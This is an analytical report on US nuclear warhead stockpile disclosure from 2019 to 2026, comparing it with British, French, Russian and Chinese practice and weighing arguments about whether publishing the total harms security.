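The next NPT Review Conference met in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the September 2021 total there, as Clinton had announced the first release in 2010. He gave only the percentage by which the stockpile had shrunk since 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* calls this "probably a reaction" to the invasion,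 but that is conjecture. The war may well have made August 2022 seem a bad time for disclosure, but it was still going on when the same administration published the number in July 2024.

The number itself doesn't suggest a reason for withholding it either. The September 2021 total was 3,713, which was 37 lower than the previous one, so Blinken would have been announcing a small decrease.

FAS asked formally and received two refusals in the spring of 2023, this time from both departments. Between the two refusals, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, met in Hiroshima and praised the publication of data on nuclear arsenals. The second refusal, for the 2022 total, came on 6 June. That day the American ambassador Bruce Turner addressed a session on nuclear transparency at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and had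 to use the figures for 2020.

FAS called the policy self-contradictory. It said that diplomats could hardly press Russia and China for figures their own government was withholding, and that American voters were losing the means to check what officials said abroad. FAS had made the first argument against Trump's refusal in 2019. That argument applied at least as well to Biden's refusal, because his administration had publicly endorsed transparency and then stopped practising it.

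### The 2024 reversal

In February 2024 the government refused to release the 2023 total as well, but this time it told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that "if a different decision is made in the future, we will notify you". In March FAS wrote to Biden himself, which made sense because the president settles disagreements between the two departments. According to FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, FAS used the letter to repeat the case about diplomacy and domestic debate. It added that dismantlement figures show other countries that the United States is taking retired warheads apart instead of keeping them in reserve.

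In July the NNSA published the September 2023 figure of 3,748 warheads, along with the two totals that the departments had refused to release the year before. Kristensen and his colleagues describe this as a positive response to an FAS request. The letter to Biden may have helped, but the government has not explained why it could publish a number in July that it could not release in February. The reason it gave for the release repeated a sentence from the October 2021 announcement word for word.

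The NNSA's first version of the chart showed the stockpile's decline since 2012 incorrectly, and the agency later corrected it. ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024) wrongly gives 3,713 as the figure from the October 2021 release. That is the total for September 2021, which the government first published in July 2024. The October 2021 release gave 3,750, as ExchangeMonitor correctly reported at the time. The stockpile had therefore shrunk by two warheads from the last number the public had seen.

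FAS attributed recent changes in the stockpile's size, including the rise in fiscal year 2022, to warheads moving in and out for maintenance and life extension, rather than to any decision to enlarge or shrink it. The United States dismantled 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023, the fewest in any year since the published series began in 1994.

The number of retired warheads is harder to interpret. Officials put it at about 2,000 in both September 2020 and September 2023. Technicians dismantled 405 warheads in those three years, while the stockpile shrank by only two, so subtraction would leave about 1,600 retired warheads. The officials may have rounded heavily. FAS had estimated 1,336 before the release and afterward thought it had missed how slow dismantlement had become, but Kristensen and his colleagues again estimated about 1,342 in early 2026. The retired count is uncertain by several hundred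 warheads, while the government publishes an exact number for the stockpile.

### The position in 2026

The September 2023 total is still the latest official figure. In their 2026 survey, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the stockpile has since fallen to about 3,700. They write that publication "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power". That fits the record better than a party divide does, since a Republican administration released the 2017 total and a Democratic one refused to release three totals in a row.

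The last official figure for deployed US warheads, 1,419 as of 1 March 2023, is just as old. Washington stopped publishing its treaty totals after May 2023, in answer to Russia's decision that February to suspend its part in New START.

Trump's second administration has not renounced stockpile transparency. On 1 May 2026, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw delivered the U.S. government's *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) in New York. He listed public transparency about the stockpile, "including as recently as September 2023", among American steps towards disarmament. That is the date of the stockpile count, which the Biden administration released ten months later. Yeaw also said that the United States had just presented proposals on transparency to the four other nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, but he did not announce a new total.

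It is hard to tell from this whether the administration has decided against publishing or has not considered the question. No later request, refusal or release has come to light. The NNSA has withheld other information about warheads. In July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reported that the agency had redacted an entire unclassified summary of a study on how plutonium ages. That was a separate decision about technical findings, so it is weak evidence about the stockpile total. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the totals for three Septembers are now unpublished.

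## Did other nuclear-armed states follow?

Britain published a limit on its warheads 23 days after the United States released its total in May 2010. No other government published a first figure in response. France had already announced a limit in 2008, and Russia and China have never given a total. Britain withdrew some of its figures in 2021 and France withdrew all of its own in March 2026, so both now publish less than they did at the end of 2010.

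### Britain

Until May 2010 Britain gave only the number of warheads it called "operationally available", which was up to 160. It admitted having others for routine processing, maintenance and logistics, but kept their number secret, according to the UK government's *UK Minister attends Review Conference following UK disclosure of nuclear stockpile* (2010).

On 26 May, two weeks after the coalition government took office, Foreign Secretary William Hague told the House of Commons that Britain's whole stockpile would "not exceed 225 nuclear warheads". In the debate, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Affairs and Defence* (2010), he assured members that the disclosure did not threaten British security and hoped it would build trust between states with and without nuclear weapons. In June he told the House that he had meant it as "an immediate contribution" to that trust, according to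 Hansard (2010), Parliament's official record.

Britain's figure of 225 warheads was a ceiling, whereas the American figure of 5,113 was a count on a particular day. A government that publishes only a ceiling can add or remove warheads below it without telling anyone. British officials did not agree on whether 225 was also the actual number. The Foreign Office said it was, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Britain opens up says it has 225 nuclear warheads* (2010). But a Ministry of Defence letter, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UK nuclear warhead dismantlement program* (2013), put the stockpile in May 2010 at "fewer than 225".

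Kristensen (2010), in *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile*, assumed that Britain had 225 warheads. That was 25 more than he and Robert Norris had estimated, an error of 11 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the American stockpile. So although the British announcement was vaguer than the American one, it corrected outside estimates by more. The history of Britain's stockpile is still secret.

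Over the following years Britain became more open. Later in 2010 it promised to lower its stockpile ceiling to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. It also said it would limit each submarine to 40 warheads, down from 48, and eight operational missiles, and reduce its operational warheads to no more than 120. The US has never published that kind of detail with its stockpile total.

In March 2021 the UK government reversed its policy of cuts and openness. Its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* raised the ceiling to 260 warheads and ended the release of figures for the operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. *Going Ballistic*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the loss of these figures as just as important as the higher ceiling.

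The British government blamed a worsening security environment, with some states enlarging their arsenals and developing new kinds of weapons. Defence Secretary Ben Wallace named Russia and its spending on missile defence, according to the Arms Control Association. The government also defended the secrecy by saying that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors", which critics dispute. In *Conference on Disarmament*, Foreign Office minister Cleverly told diplomats in Geneva that Britain was extending its existing ambiguity about when and how it would use nuclear weapons.

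This did not strictly contradict Hague, who had said that publishing the overall ceiling was safe. Britain still publishes it. The figures ministers withdrew in 2021 were about readiness, which the United States had also refused to give in 2010.

FCDO (2021), a blog from Britain's foreign ministry, described the new ceiling of 260 warheads as an increase of about 15 percent. That is correct from 225, but 260 is 44 percent above the 180 that Britain had been working towards. The ministry also stressed that 260 was "a ceiling, not a target" and was not the actual stockpile. FAS still put the stockpile at about 225 in early 2026. The official figures are not enough to check that estimate or to tell whether Britain has added any warheads since 2021.

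*British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued that Britain had given up its ability to criticise Russian and Chinese secrecy. FAS was right that such criticism had become harder to justify, but Britain continued to criticise China. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) describes how British diplomats at an NPT meeting in 2025 contrasted China's secrecy with their own country's openness, citing parliamentary scrutiny of nuclear policy and consultations on their national report.

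### France

President Nicolas Sarkozy set the French ceiling at 300 warheads in 2008, two years before the US release. His successor François Hollande repeated it, as did Emmanuel Macron in his first term, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. France had been reducing its arsenal for years before it set the ceiling. It had more than 540 warheads in the early 1990s and has about 290 now. During the reductions, it dismantled its land-based missiles and closed the plants that made nuclear material for weapons.

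At NPT meetings in 2024 and 2025, French diplomats cited both the past cuts and the 2008 declaration as proof of openness and, like the British, contrasted their country with China. In Truthout's *As Tensions Rise Globally, Experts Call for More Nuclear Transparency* (2024), Kristensen said France was the second most transparent nuclear power, after the United States.

On 2 March 2026, at the Île-Longue submarine base, Macron ended France's policy of disclosing figures on its nuclear arsenal. He said that he had ordered the military to add warheads, and later added, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal" (English version in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, Flatoff, 2026). The increase will be the first since 1992. Macron did not give its size or a new ceiling, so France has gone further than Britain did in 2021.

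According to CSIS, France's reasons mostly concerned other countries' forces. Russia had used nuclear threats in its war against Ukraine, and China was expanding its forces quickly. Better missile defences could also stop more French warheads, so France might need more warheads to be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage. France also wanted to reassure European allies who had begun to doubt American protection. CSIS says these allies were used to American ideas about deterrence, in which numbers matter, and a French promise needed a larger force behind it.

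Secrecy fits poorly with that last purpose, because allies reading only public statements know that the French force will grow but not by how much. Paris can still tell them privately. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), the secrecy is directly tied to the expansion, since France wants adversaries to be uncertain about the size of its arsenal as it grows.

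### Russia, China and the states outside the treaty

In 2010, a Russian official told Reuters that once New START was ratified, Moscow could "consider disclosing" the total number of its deployed strategic launchers and the warheads they could carry. Kristensen called this progress but pointed out that it would not reveal the size of Russia's total stockpile. He estimated that Russia then had 12,000 warheads, of which perhaps 4,600 were operational. Russia has never published a figure that includes its stored and tactical warheads.

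Russia denies that it is secretive. In statements that Hartwell and Spilman quote, its diplomats say Russia regularly submits the national reports that the nuclear powers have agreed on, and that the NPT requires nothing more. They argue that arsenals differ so much that "mechanically increasing transparency" could raise the risk of conflict, and that each state should decide how open it can safely be. They also accuse other governments of trying to turn the treaty's reviews into "a means of oversight and coercion".

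Moscow may also have an unstated reason for not publishing its total. Outsiders already know roughly how many strategic warheads Russia has. If they had an official total, they could subtract the strategic warheads and estimate the number of tactical warheads much more accurately. Washington has long wanted to negotiate about tactical warheads.

China also says that states can accept different degrees of transparency, depending on the size of their forces, their nuclear policies and the threats they face. Its diplomats call transparency "a means, not an end" and say it must serve disarmament. They object to a standard reporting form, which they say would favour some nuclear powers over others. They see China's main contribution as its "stable, consistent and predictable" nuclear policy, which includes a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

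The argument from size was easier to make in 2010, when Kristensen put the Chinese stockpile at about 240 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. China still has less than a sixth of the American number. But a stockpile two and a half times its 2010 size is hard to describe as stable, and other governments cannot use a promise about when China would use its weapons to work out how many it is building. Kristensen said in 2024 that China had become somewhat less secretive about its weapons and bases as it expanded them, but China has not become more open about its numbers.

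India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the NPT's reporting system for nuclear powers, and none publishes a total. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Truthout quotes Kristensen as calling Israel a "black box" and North Korea "propaganda transparent", because it boasts about its growing capabilities to attract attention and frighten others. He also found India and Pakistan lacking in transparency, in different ways. In 2010 he said declarations from both would be welcome, but neither has made one.

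### What the NPT powers agreed to report

The NPT provides for international inspections to check that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promises, but it has no similar check on disarmament by the nuclear powers. The states without weapons have sought reports to make up for this since 1995, when they gave up considerable leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. In exchange, they wanted the nuclear powers to account for their progress at regular reviews. The 2000 Review Conference called for "regular reports" from all members.

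The 2010 conference, where Clinton announced the US release, went a little further. According to Hartwell's *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (2026), its 64-point action plan called on the nuclear powers to report in 2014 on their disarmament steps and encouraged them to agree on a standard form. Australia and New Zealand had wanted the reports to cover warhead and launcher numbers, strategic and tactical reductions, nuclear doctrine, and policy on nuclear material for weapons, but the conference did not require any of that detail.

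The five nuclear powers, led by France, wrote a common framework for their reports before the 2014 meeting. It has shared headings for disarmament, non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and other measures, but doesn't prescribe any figures. They also agreed on a glossary of 227 nuclear terms, a project led by China. By 2022 their reports had nearly identical headings, though the contents were very different.

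| 2022 national report | Warhead numbers | Dismantlement | Nuclear material for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stockpile total | Cumulative totals | Quantities |
| Britain | Ceiling | Past reductions, no specific figures | No quantities |
| France | Ceiling | Past reductions, a few figures | Closure of production plants |
| Russia | No total; cites treaty limits | Mentioned only through past treaties | Past disposal and plant closures |
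| China | None | Not mentioned | Past cuts in production, no quantities |

Hartwell thinks this flexibility has kept all five governments reporting. That seems right, but the flexibility also means the reports mainly contain what each government was already willing to publish. The American report included a total because Washington had already released one, and French diplomats could leave the ceiling out of their next report without breaking any agreement.

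States without nuclear weapons have asked for much more. The Non-Aligned Movement, the largest group within the NPT, wants each nuclear power to report the number, type and status of its warheads, its launchers, and its stocks of nuclear material. A smaller group that includes Japan, Australia and Germany has been promoting a standard reporting form since 2011. Many states also want a session to question the nuclear powers about their reports.

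These proposals have repeatedly failed to win consensus. China, Russia and Iran rejected a set of them in 2023. The United States supports questioning only if all five powers take part. Britain and the United States both oppose timelines and numerical targets for disarmament. Russia and China want reports from American allies that host US nuclear weapons or rely on them for protection, but the United States refuses because this would create a new class of treaty members. American and British support for stronger reporting was slightly weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

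States without nuclear weapons may care less about stockpile numbers than the effort spent on them suggests. Tytti Erästö, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attended the NPT meeting in July 2024, the month the United States resumed publication. She told Truthout that the United States "wins points" for its openness but that most of these states are more interested in actual reductions. She still valued the figures because they make it possible to measure reductions and can serve as a basis for negotiation.

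The Non-Aligned Movement's demands fit her account. Its members want the numbers so that they can check whether the nuclear powers are disarming, and they also want deadlines. They reject the idea that transparency is mainly a way to build confidence before disarmament can begin. A published total that stays at about 3,750 for several years, as the American one did, would show them very little progress.

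### The 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to the members because he could see they would not agree. The conference failed mainly over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept, not over transparency.

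One of the proposals that was not adopted, though, was the draft's provision for "structured, in-person discussions" of the nuclear powers' national reports at the following conference, which many states had wanted for years. Each nuclear power would still have been free to decide what to put in its report, and the next conference is not until 2031.

On 21 May 2026 the United States, Britain and France jointly encouraged all five nuclear powers to hold talks on strategic stability and "promote mutual transparency". The word "mutual" marks a change from 2010, when the American and British governments published first and hoped that others would follow. It also suited the three governments, since the newest American total was more than two years old, Britain had withdrawn its operational figures, and France had stopped publishing eleven weeks earlier.

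China had already turned down the American proposal for such talks. On 29 April its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, called it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that China had "no interest". Flatoff and Kimball write that the five powers did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Afterwards six states without nuclear weapons, including Ireland, Brazil and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility.

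### Did the American example make a difference?

The sequence of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | United States | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Total still secret | France announces a ceiling of 300 |
| May 2010 | Publishes 5,113 | Britain announces a ceiling of 225 |
| April 2019 to January 2021 | Refuses or withholds three totals | France keeps its ceiling |
| March 2021 | No new total | Britain raises its ceiling and withdraws its operational figures |
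| October 2021 | Publishes the three missing totals | Britain keeps its operational figures secret |
| July 2024 | Publishes three more totals | No change |
| March 2026 | No total since September 2023 | France announces an increase and stops publishing |

The French ceiling cannot have been a response to the American release. Britain is the only real candidate for having followed the American example, and the evidence that it did is fairly good. Hague told the Commons that Britain's disclosure, "together with similar announcements made by the United States and France", would help to set a standard for others. He also announced a review of British policy on using nuclear weapons and said that the United States had just done the same. Kristensen wrote that day that Britain had followed the French and American examples.

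The US release probably made the British announcement easier and may have brought it forward, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. Hague did not say that Britain would have kept the number secret without the earlier disclosures. His party had promised in opposition to take a leading role at the Review Conference, the coalition agreement repeated the promise, and by 26 May the conference had only two days left. The new government needed something to announce in New York, and a warhead figure could be provided quickly and easily. Britain had also been publishing part of the number for years, and it chose a ceiling, as France had, instead of a count and a history like the American ones.

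Openness has not spread further. Any pressure Russia and China felt did not lead either to publish a stockpile number in sixteen years, including the years when the United States was publishing regularly. Paul Ingram of BASIC, a British disarmament think tank, had predicted in BASIC's *British last-minute contribution to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* that Britain's step would help encourage both countries to be more open. Kristensen had expected the same of the American release.

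Neither Britain nor France gave American secrecy as a reason for its reversal, although the timing would allow a link. Britain withdrew its figures a few months after the first Trump administration's last refusal, and France did so during the present gap. But France kept its ceiling throughout the refusals of 2019 to 2021 and gave it again in its 2022 national report. Britain did not restore its operational figures when the Biden administration resumed publication, and it reconfirmed its policy in 2023.

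Planned increases explain the reversals much better. Britain raised its ceiling and withdrew its operational figures in the same document, and Macron announced a larger arsenal and an end to publication in the same speech. Both governments had published figures while their numbers were flat or falling. They may have stopped because a growing total is embarrassing, or because they planned more warheads in response to threats and wanted to reveal less for the same reason. These two cases don't show which motive applied.

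The United States does not fit this pattern. The Pentagon withheld a falling total in 2019, and the Biden administration published two totals that had risen slightly. These changes were all much smaller than the increases that Britain allowed for and France has ordered, so the United States has not yet had to decide whether to disclose an increase that large.

American policy influenced the French decision in a different way. France consulted Washington before the announcement, and Macron referred to the latest US defence strategy in his speech. Doubts about American protection were among his reasons for a larger arsenal. Publishing the American total could do little to ease those doubts, because they concerned what the United States would do in a war, and Europeans already knew roughly how many warheads it had.

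## Could publishing the total harm security?

Arthur Money was the last US official to give a security reason for secrecy in writing, in December 2000, as far as the public record shows. The refusals since 2010 cited only the law. Anyone weighing the case for secrecy has to piece it together from newspaper editorials, anonymous remarks, British and French government statements, and the objections that supporters of publication expected.

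An opponent of publication could argue that uncertainty about the total deters attack, that knowing the total helps a rival plan, or that Washington could have gotten something in exchange for disclosing it. A falling number might also worry allies, and the total might help someone build a bomb. Most of these arguments depend on how much a rival learns from the official total beyond what it already knew.

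### How close outsiders came

The estimates by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) are the best public guide to what rivals could already have known about the stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues draw on government statements, budgets, treaty data, press reports and satellite images, and check them against one another and, where they can, in private talks with officials. Foreign intelligence services can read the estimates for free and add their own sources. The gap between an FAS estimate and the official total is therefore a fair guide to the most a rival could have learned from the release.

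| 30 September | Official total | Earlier FAS estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200, then 5,100 | 1.7 percent, then 0.3 percent |
| 2013 | 4,804 | 4,650 | 3.2 percent |
| 2014 | 4,717 | 43 warheads away | 0.9 percent |
| 2016 | 4,018 | 4,480 | 11.5 percent |
| 2017 | 3,822 | About 4,000 | About 5 percent |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 3,800 | 1.3 percent |
| 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | 1.1 percent |

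FAS has given two figures for its error in 2010, and both are correct because they refer to different estimates. The error of 87 warheads, which Kristensen reported on the day of the release, is for the estimate of 5,200 that he and Robert Norris had published in February 2009. The error of 13, which FAS quoted in 2019, is for their latest estimate before the release, which the Lawrence Journal-World gave as 5,100. The February estimate was more accurate than the error of 87 suggests, because the official count was for September. The stockpile shrank by 160 warheads during that fiscal year, so if it shrank steadily, it held about 5,200 in February.

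FAS's errors in 2020 and 2023 were small partly because it had earlier official totals to build on and the stockpile had hardly changed. Repeating the last published total would have given an error of 72 warheads in 2021, compared with 50 for FAS, and two warheads in 2024, compared with 40 for FAS.

The stockpile was much harder to estimate when the government was making large cuts. In December 2007 the White House announced that the stockpile would fall to almost half its 2001 level by the end of that year, five years ahead of schedule. Until then, Kristensen and Norris had put it at about 9,900, according to Kristensen's *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts*. The official totals published later were 7,853 for September 2006 and 5,709 for September 2007, so their estimate was a quarter too high by the first total and more than 70 percent too high by the second. They corrected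 it to about 5,400 on the day of the announcement by applying the White House's percentage to their figure for 2001. The good estimate of February 2009 therefore owed a lot to an official statement made while the total was still secret.

Something similar happened in January 2017, when *United States nuclear forces, 2017* (Kristensen and Norris, 2017) put the stockpile at 4,480, the same figure as a year earlier. Later that month, according to Kristensen's *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts*, Vice President Joe Biden announced a total of 4,018. The government had removed 553 warheads in one fiscal year, and outsiders had missed most of the cut. The Federation of American Scientists then based its next estimate on the new total. That estimate, "around 4,000" in *NNSA's New Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan*, missed most of the following year's cut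 too.

Officials also gave approximate totals in years when the exact total was secret. Kristensen and Norris (2012) noted in *Nuclear Notebook* that in March 2011 the national security adviser spoke of "approximately 5,000 warheads". Percentages revealed more, because the 1967 peak of 31,255 is public and anyone told the percentage by which the stockpile has fallen since then can work out the current total to within a few hundred.

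Donald Cook, who ran defence programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), once said the stockpile had been reduced by 87 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* calculated that this would leave 4,063 warheads, far below its own estimate. When Kristensen asked him about the figure, Cook said he had made a mistake and corrected it to "approximately 85%", which fits any total from about 4,530 to 4,845. Kristensen's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* says the estimate of 4,650 was based partly on that reply. The estimate was 154 warheads too low.

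These comparisons only partly measure what a rival learns from an official total. They show how far off the FAS estimates were, but nobody outside the government knew that at the time. An analyst in late 2016 could not tell whether the estimate was off by 1 percent or 11. An official total settles the question, and a foreign planner may value that certainty even when the estimate proves right.

### Does uncertainty deter?

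The Washington Times argued in its 2010 editorial that "a healthy dread" of American nuclear weapons had kept the country safe. But dread of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on their exact number, so this is a weak version of the argument.

Britain gave a better argument for secrecy in 2021, and France's decision to stop publishing in 2026 rests on similar reasoning. A government considering a surprise attack to destroy another's arsenal has to be confident of hitting nearly all of it, and it can't be if it doesn't know how many warheads there are. This argument is strongest for a small arsenal. An uncertainty of 50 warheads is more than a fifth of the British stockpile as FAS estimates it, but little more than 1 percent of the American one.

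The main obstacle for anyone attacking the United States is its submarines at sea, and knowing the stockpile total does not help find them. Kristensen and his colleagues estimate that American submarine missiles carry about 970 warheads. The Pentagon concluded in 2012 that no plausible growth in Russia's strategic forces would give Moscow a significant military advantage, chiefly because of those submarines. If hundreds of extra Russian warheads would not matter, slightly better knowledge of the American total probably would not either. However, the Pentagon was considering only Russia, and it reached its conclusion before China's build-up.

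Some supporters of publication claim instead that it helps security, but this claim is no stronger. *The Pentagon Refuses to Disclose the Size of the Nuclear Arsenal*, a response to the 2019 refusal from the think tank American Security Project, argues that deterrence depends on each side knowing what the other has. A rival does need to know that retaliation would be devastating, but it would know that whether the United States had 3,000 warheads or 4,500.

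Uncertainty can also lead a rival to overestimate a stockpile and build more weapons in response. FAS says that secrecy "fuels worst-case planning". This could have happened in 2007, when the best public estimate, 9,900 warheads, did not reflect that the United States had cut its stockpile by thousands. Kristensen wrote at the time that "one can only imagine the misperceptions" this caused in other nuclear powers. But FAS offers no example of a government that built more warheads because the American number was secret, and Russian intelligence may never have believed the public estimate.

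### Working out the reserve

Money's 2000 argument about warheads in storage has held up better. A rival that knows the total and roughly how many warheads are deployed can subtract to estimate the reserve. Norris and Kristensen (2010) did this in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, within weeks of the first release. They counted about 2,468 operational warheads, which left approximately 2,600 in reserve. A foreign planner would want that number because the reserve limits how many warheads the United States could add to its missiles and bombers in a crisis.

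The stockpile total matters more now that New START has expired. Kristensen and his colleagues say that both the United States and Russia could now load several hundred stored warheads onto their launchers. They estimate the American reserve at about 1,930 warheads.

Outsiders can estimate the reserve by subtracting deployed warheads from the total, so an error in the total produces an equal error in the reserve, and a larger one in percentage terms. In 2009 the error was 87 warheads, only about 3 percent of that year's reserve. In January 2017, Kristensen and Norris had estimated a total of 4,480 warheads, with 1,740 deployed, which implied a reserve of 2,740. Using the official total instead gives 2,278. A rival with no better source than FAS would have overestimated the reserve by a fifth until Biden gave the official total in his speech. No other release since 2010 gave outsiders as much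 new information of military interest.

Even then, a rival could not tell how quickly the remaining warheads could return to service, which was the other half of Money's concern. The administration did not say which warheads it had cut. Kristensen guessed that they were mostly surplus types the military had planned to retire anyway. FAS wrote "We just don't know at this point" about the possible causes of the 20-warhead rise in fiscal year 2019.

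The Obama administration announced the 2016 cut as an achievement, so it presumably saw little danger in revealing a smaller reserve. It had also decided in 2013 that the reserve was too big. A government that was short of spare warheads, or was secretly adding to them, would have a better reason to withhold its total. The published totals do not suggest that the United States was in either position when it refused to release them.

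### Giving away a bargaining chip

If Moscow valued the American total, Washington gave up the chance to trade the number when it published first. No US official has made this argument on the record. The closest is an anonymous official's complaint to Aftergood in 2019 that Russia and China had not become more open in return. *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*, a 2024 report on the defence news site The War Zone, suggested that American transparency might seem less worthwhile if it remained "a one-way street".

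Kristensen (2015), in *Obama Administration Releases New Nuclear Warhead Numbers*, predicted that opponents, who "can't really say this harms U.S. national security", would complain that nobody had responded in kind. Four years later the anonymous official made that complaint. It is a fair criticism of the policy's results, but the lack of a benefit is not a harm. Publication weakened the US position in negotiations only if Russia or China would have given something up in exchange for the number.

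There is no sign that either government would have traded anything for the number. The United States withheld new totals from 2019 until October 2021 and again until July 2024, and neither government publicly offered anything for them. This isn't conclusive, because there is also no public record of Washington proposing such a trade. But in most years Russia could already find an estimate in a magazine that was within a percent or two of the real number, so it had little reason to offer much for it.

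The United States has withheld what Russia would find more useful than the total, such as a breakdown by warhead type and readiness, and access for inspectors. It can still trade these. It can't take back the totals it has already published, but it can withhold the next one, since each year's count is new.

The record gives no better support to FAS's opposite claim, that secrecy weakens American negotiators. Russia has published no total under either American policy.

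### What allies might conclude

Countries that rely on American protection might take a falling total as a sign that the protection is weakening. This argument, too, is mostly a reconstruction. When the official total fell to 3,822, Kristensen, in *Despite Rhetoric, US Stockpile Continues to Decline*, expected "defense hawks home and abroad" to say that the drop undermined deterrence and the reassurance of allies, but he named nobody who had said so. The Washington Times editorial quoted John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, warning that some countries might seek their own nuclear weapons if America stopped protecting them, but he was not talking about publishing a number.

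Publishing the total could, in principle, make allies doubt American promises to defend them. Allies cannot test those promises in advance, so their politicians and voters look for signs of commitment, and a US total that shrinks while China's grows is an easy one to cite. Secrecy would at least avoid publicizing that comparison.

Several American allies seem to favor disclosure. Japan, Germany and Australia depend on American nuclear protection, and all three belong to the group that has campaigned since 2011 for nuclear powers to report their arsenals on a standard form. Their governments may be less nervous about the numbers than their critics at home, but those governments would be the first to ask for secrecy if publication were frightening people. The United States can also explain a reduction to its allies privately before publishing it.

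Kristensen replied that the remaining arsenal was more than enough for the country's commitments. He pointed out that it had kept shrinking in Trump's first year, despite the president's warlike language, because the Pentagon was getting rid of warheads it didn't need. Allies may not find that reassuring. But the total has since levelled off, falling by only 2 percent between September 2017 and September 2023, so publishing it now would show allies little decline to worry about.

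### The proliferation objection

The intelligence officials who objected in 2010 were worried about what a bomb-maker might infer by combining the total with other published figures, not about the total alone. Officials who decide what to classify have to consider such combinations, because a number that is harmless by itself may reveal something sensitive when combined with another. The possible harm was also more serious than in the other arguments, and making the total secret again could not undo it.

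The Week's *Counting up the nukes* reported the administration's answer that the information was already public. The intelligence review before the release is still secret, so outsiders have to take the Department of Defense official's word that it found no proliferation risk. His conclusion is still plausible, because an average across a large arsenal of varied and highly developed weapons would be a poor guide for someone building a first weapon.

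Any danger came mainly from the first release, which made almost half a century of totals public at once. A would-be bomb-maker would learn almost nothing from one more total of about 3,750, so the objection cannot explain why the government refused to publish in 2019 or 2023.

### Where the official figures added most

Outsiders were worse at estimating how many warheads the United States was dismantling. While the figures were secret, FAS assumed a rate of 300 a year, which would have meant 900 in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. The actual total was 711, and for fiscal year 2020 the assumed rate was more than 60 percent too high.

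Errors of this kind build up in the estimate of retired warheads, because every warhead that technicians don't dismantle stays in the queue.

| 30 September | Official count of retired warheads | FAS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "Several thousand" | 3,500 to 4,500 |
| 2014 | About 2,500 | 2,340 |
| 2020 | About 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 2023 | About 2,000 | 1,336 |

FAS's estimate of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement was 6 percent too low in 2014, 12 percent too low in 2020 and a third too low in 2023. Part of the 2023 gap may come from an error in the government's count. The official counts up to 2020 are consistent with one another. Biden gave a figure of about 2,800 in January 2017, and adding the warheads retired after that and subtracting those dismantled gives almost exactly 2,000 for September 2020. The same calculation gives about 1,600 for 2023, and FAS's estimate was only about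 260 below that. That is still an error of a sixth, while FAS's estimate of the stockpile that year was within about 1 percent.

The difference is probably that outsiders can see less of what determines the pace of dismantlement. Most of the stockpile exists to arm missiles, submarines and bombers, which outsiders can count, and until 2023 the treaty with Russia gave them regular figures for deployed warheads. All dismantlement happens at one plant, Pantex in Texas, at a pace that depends on staff, equipment and changing priorities. FAS also had the NNSA's public promise to speed up dismantlement, and its estimates went wrong when the agency slowed down instead.

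Publishing dismantlement figures seems even less dangerous than publishing the stockpile total, because retired warheads are hard to return to service. FAS had told Biden that the figures would reassure other countries, but a suspicious government could reasonably take the dismantling of only 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023 as a sign that the United States was keeping retired warheads in reserve.

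When the US publishes its stockpile total, outsiders mostly learn the timing and size of changes they would otherwise miss, and they get a fixed point for their next estimates. Publication also has a domestic benefit. Aftergood conceded in 2019 that the number had never been much of a secret, but pointed out that officials cannot discuss it in public or answer questions about it while it is classified. That restriction applies even when an FAS estimate is accurate.

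FAS's current estimate of about 3,700 warheads builds on the official total for September 2023, which is getting old. The treaty figures for deployed warheads also stopped that year. The estimate may well be right if the stockpile is still as steady as it was in 2023. If the United States has begun to add warheads, outsiders could be as slow to notice as they were with the cuts of 2007 and 2016.

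## What does a voluntary, uninspected number tell other governments?

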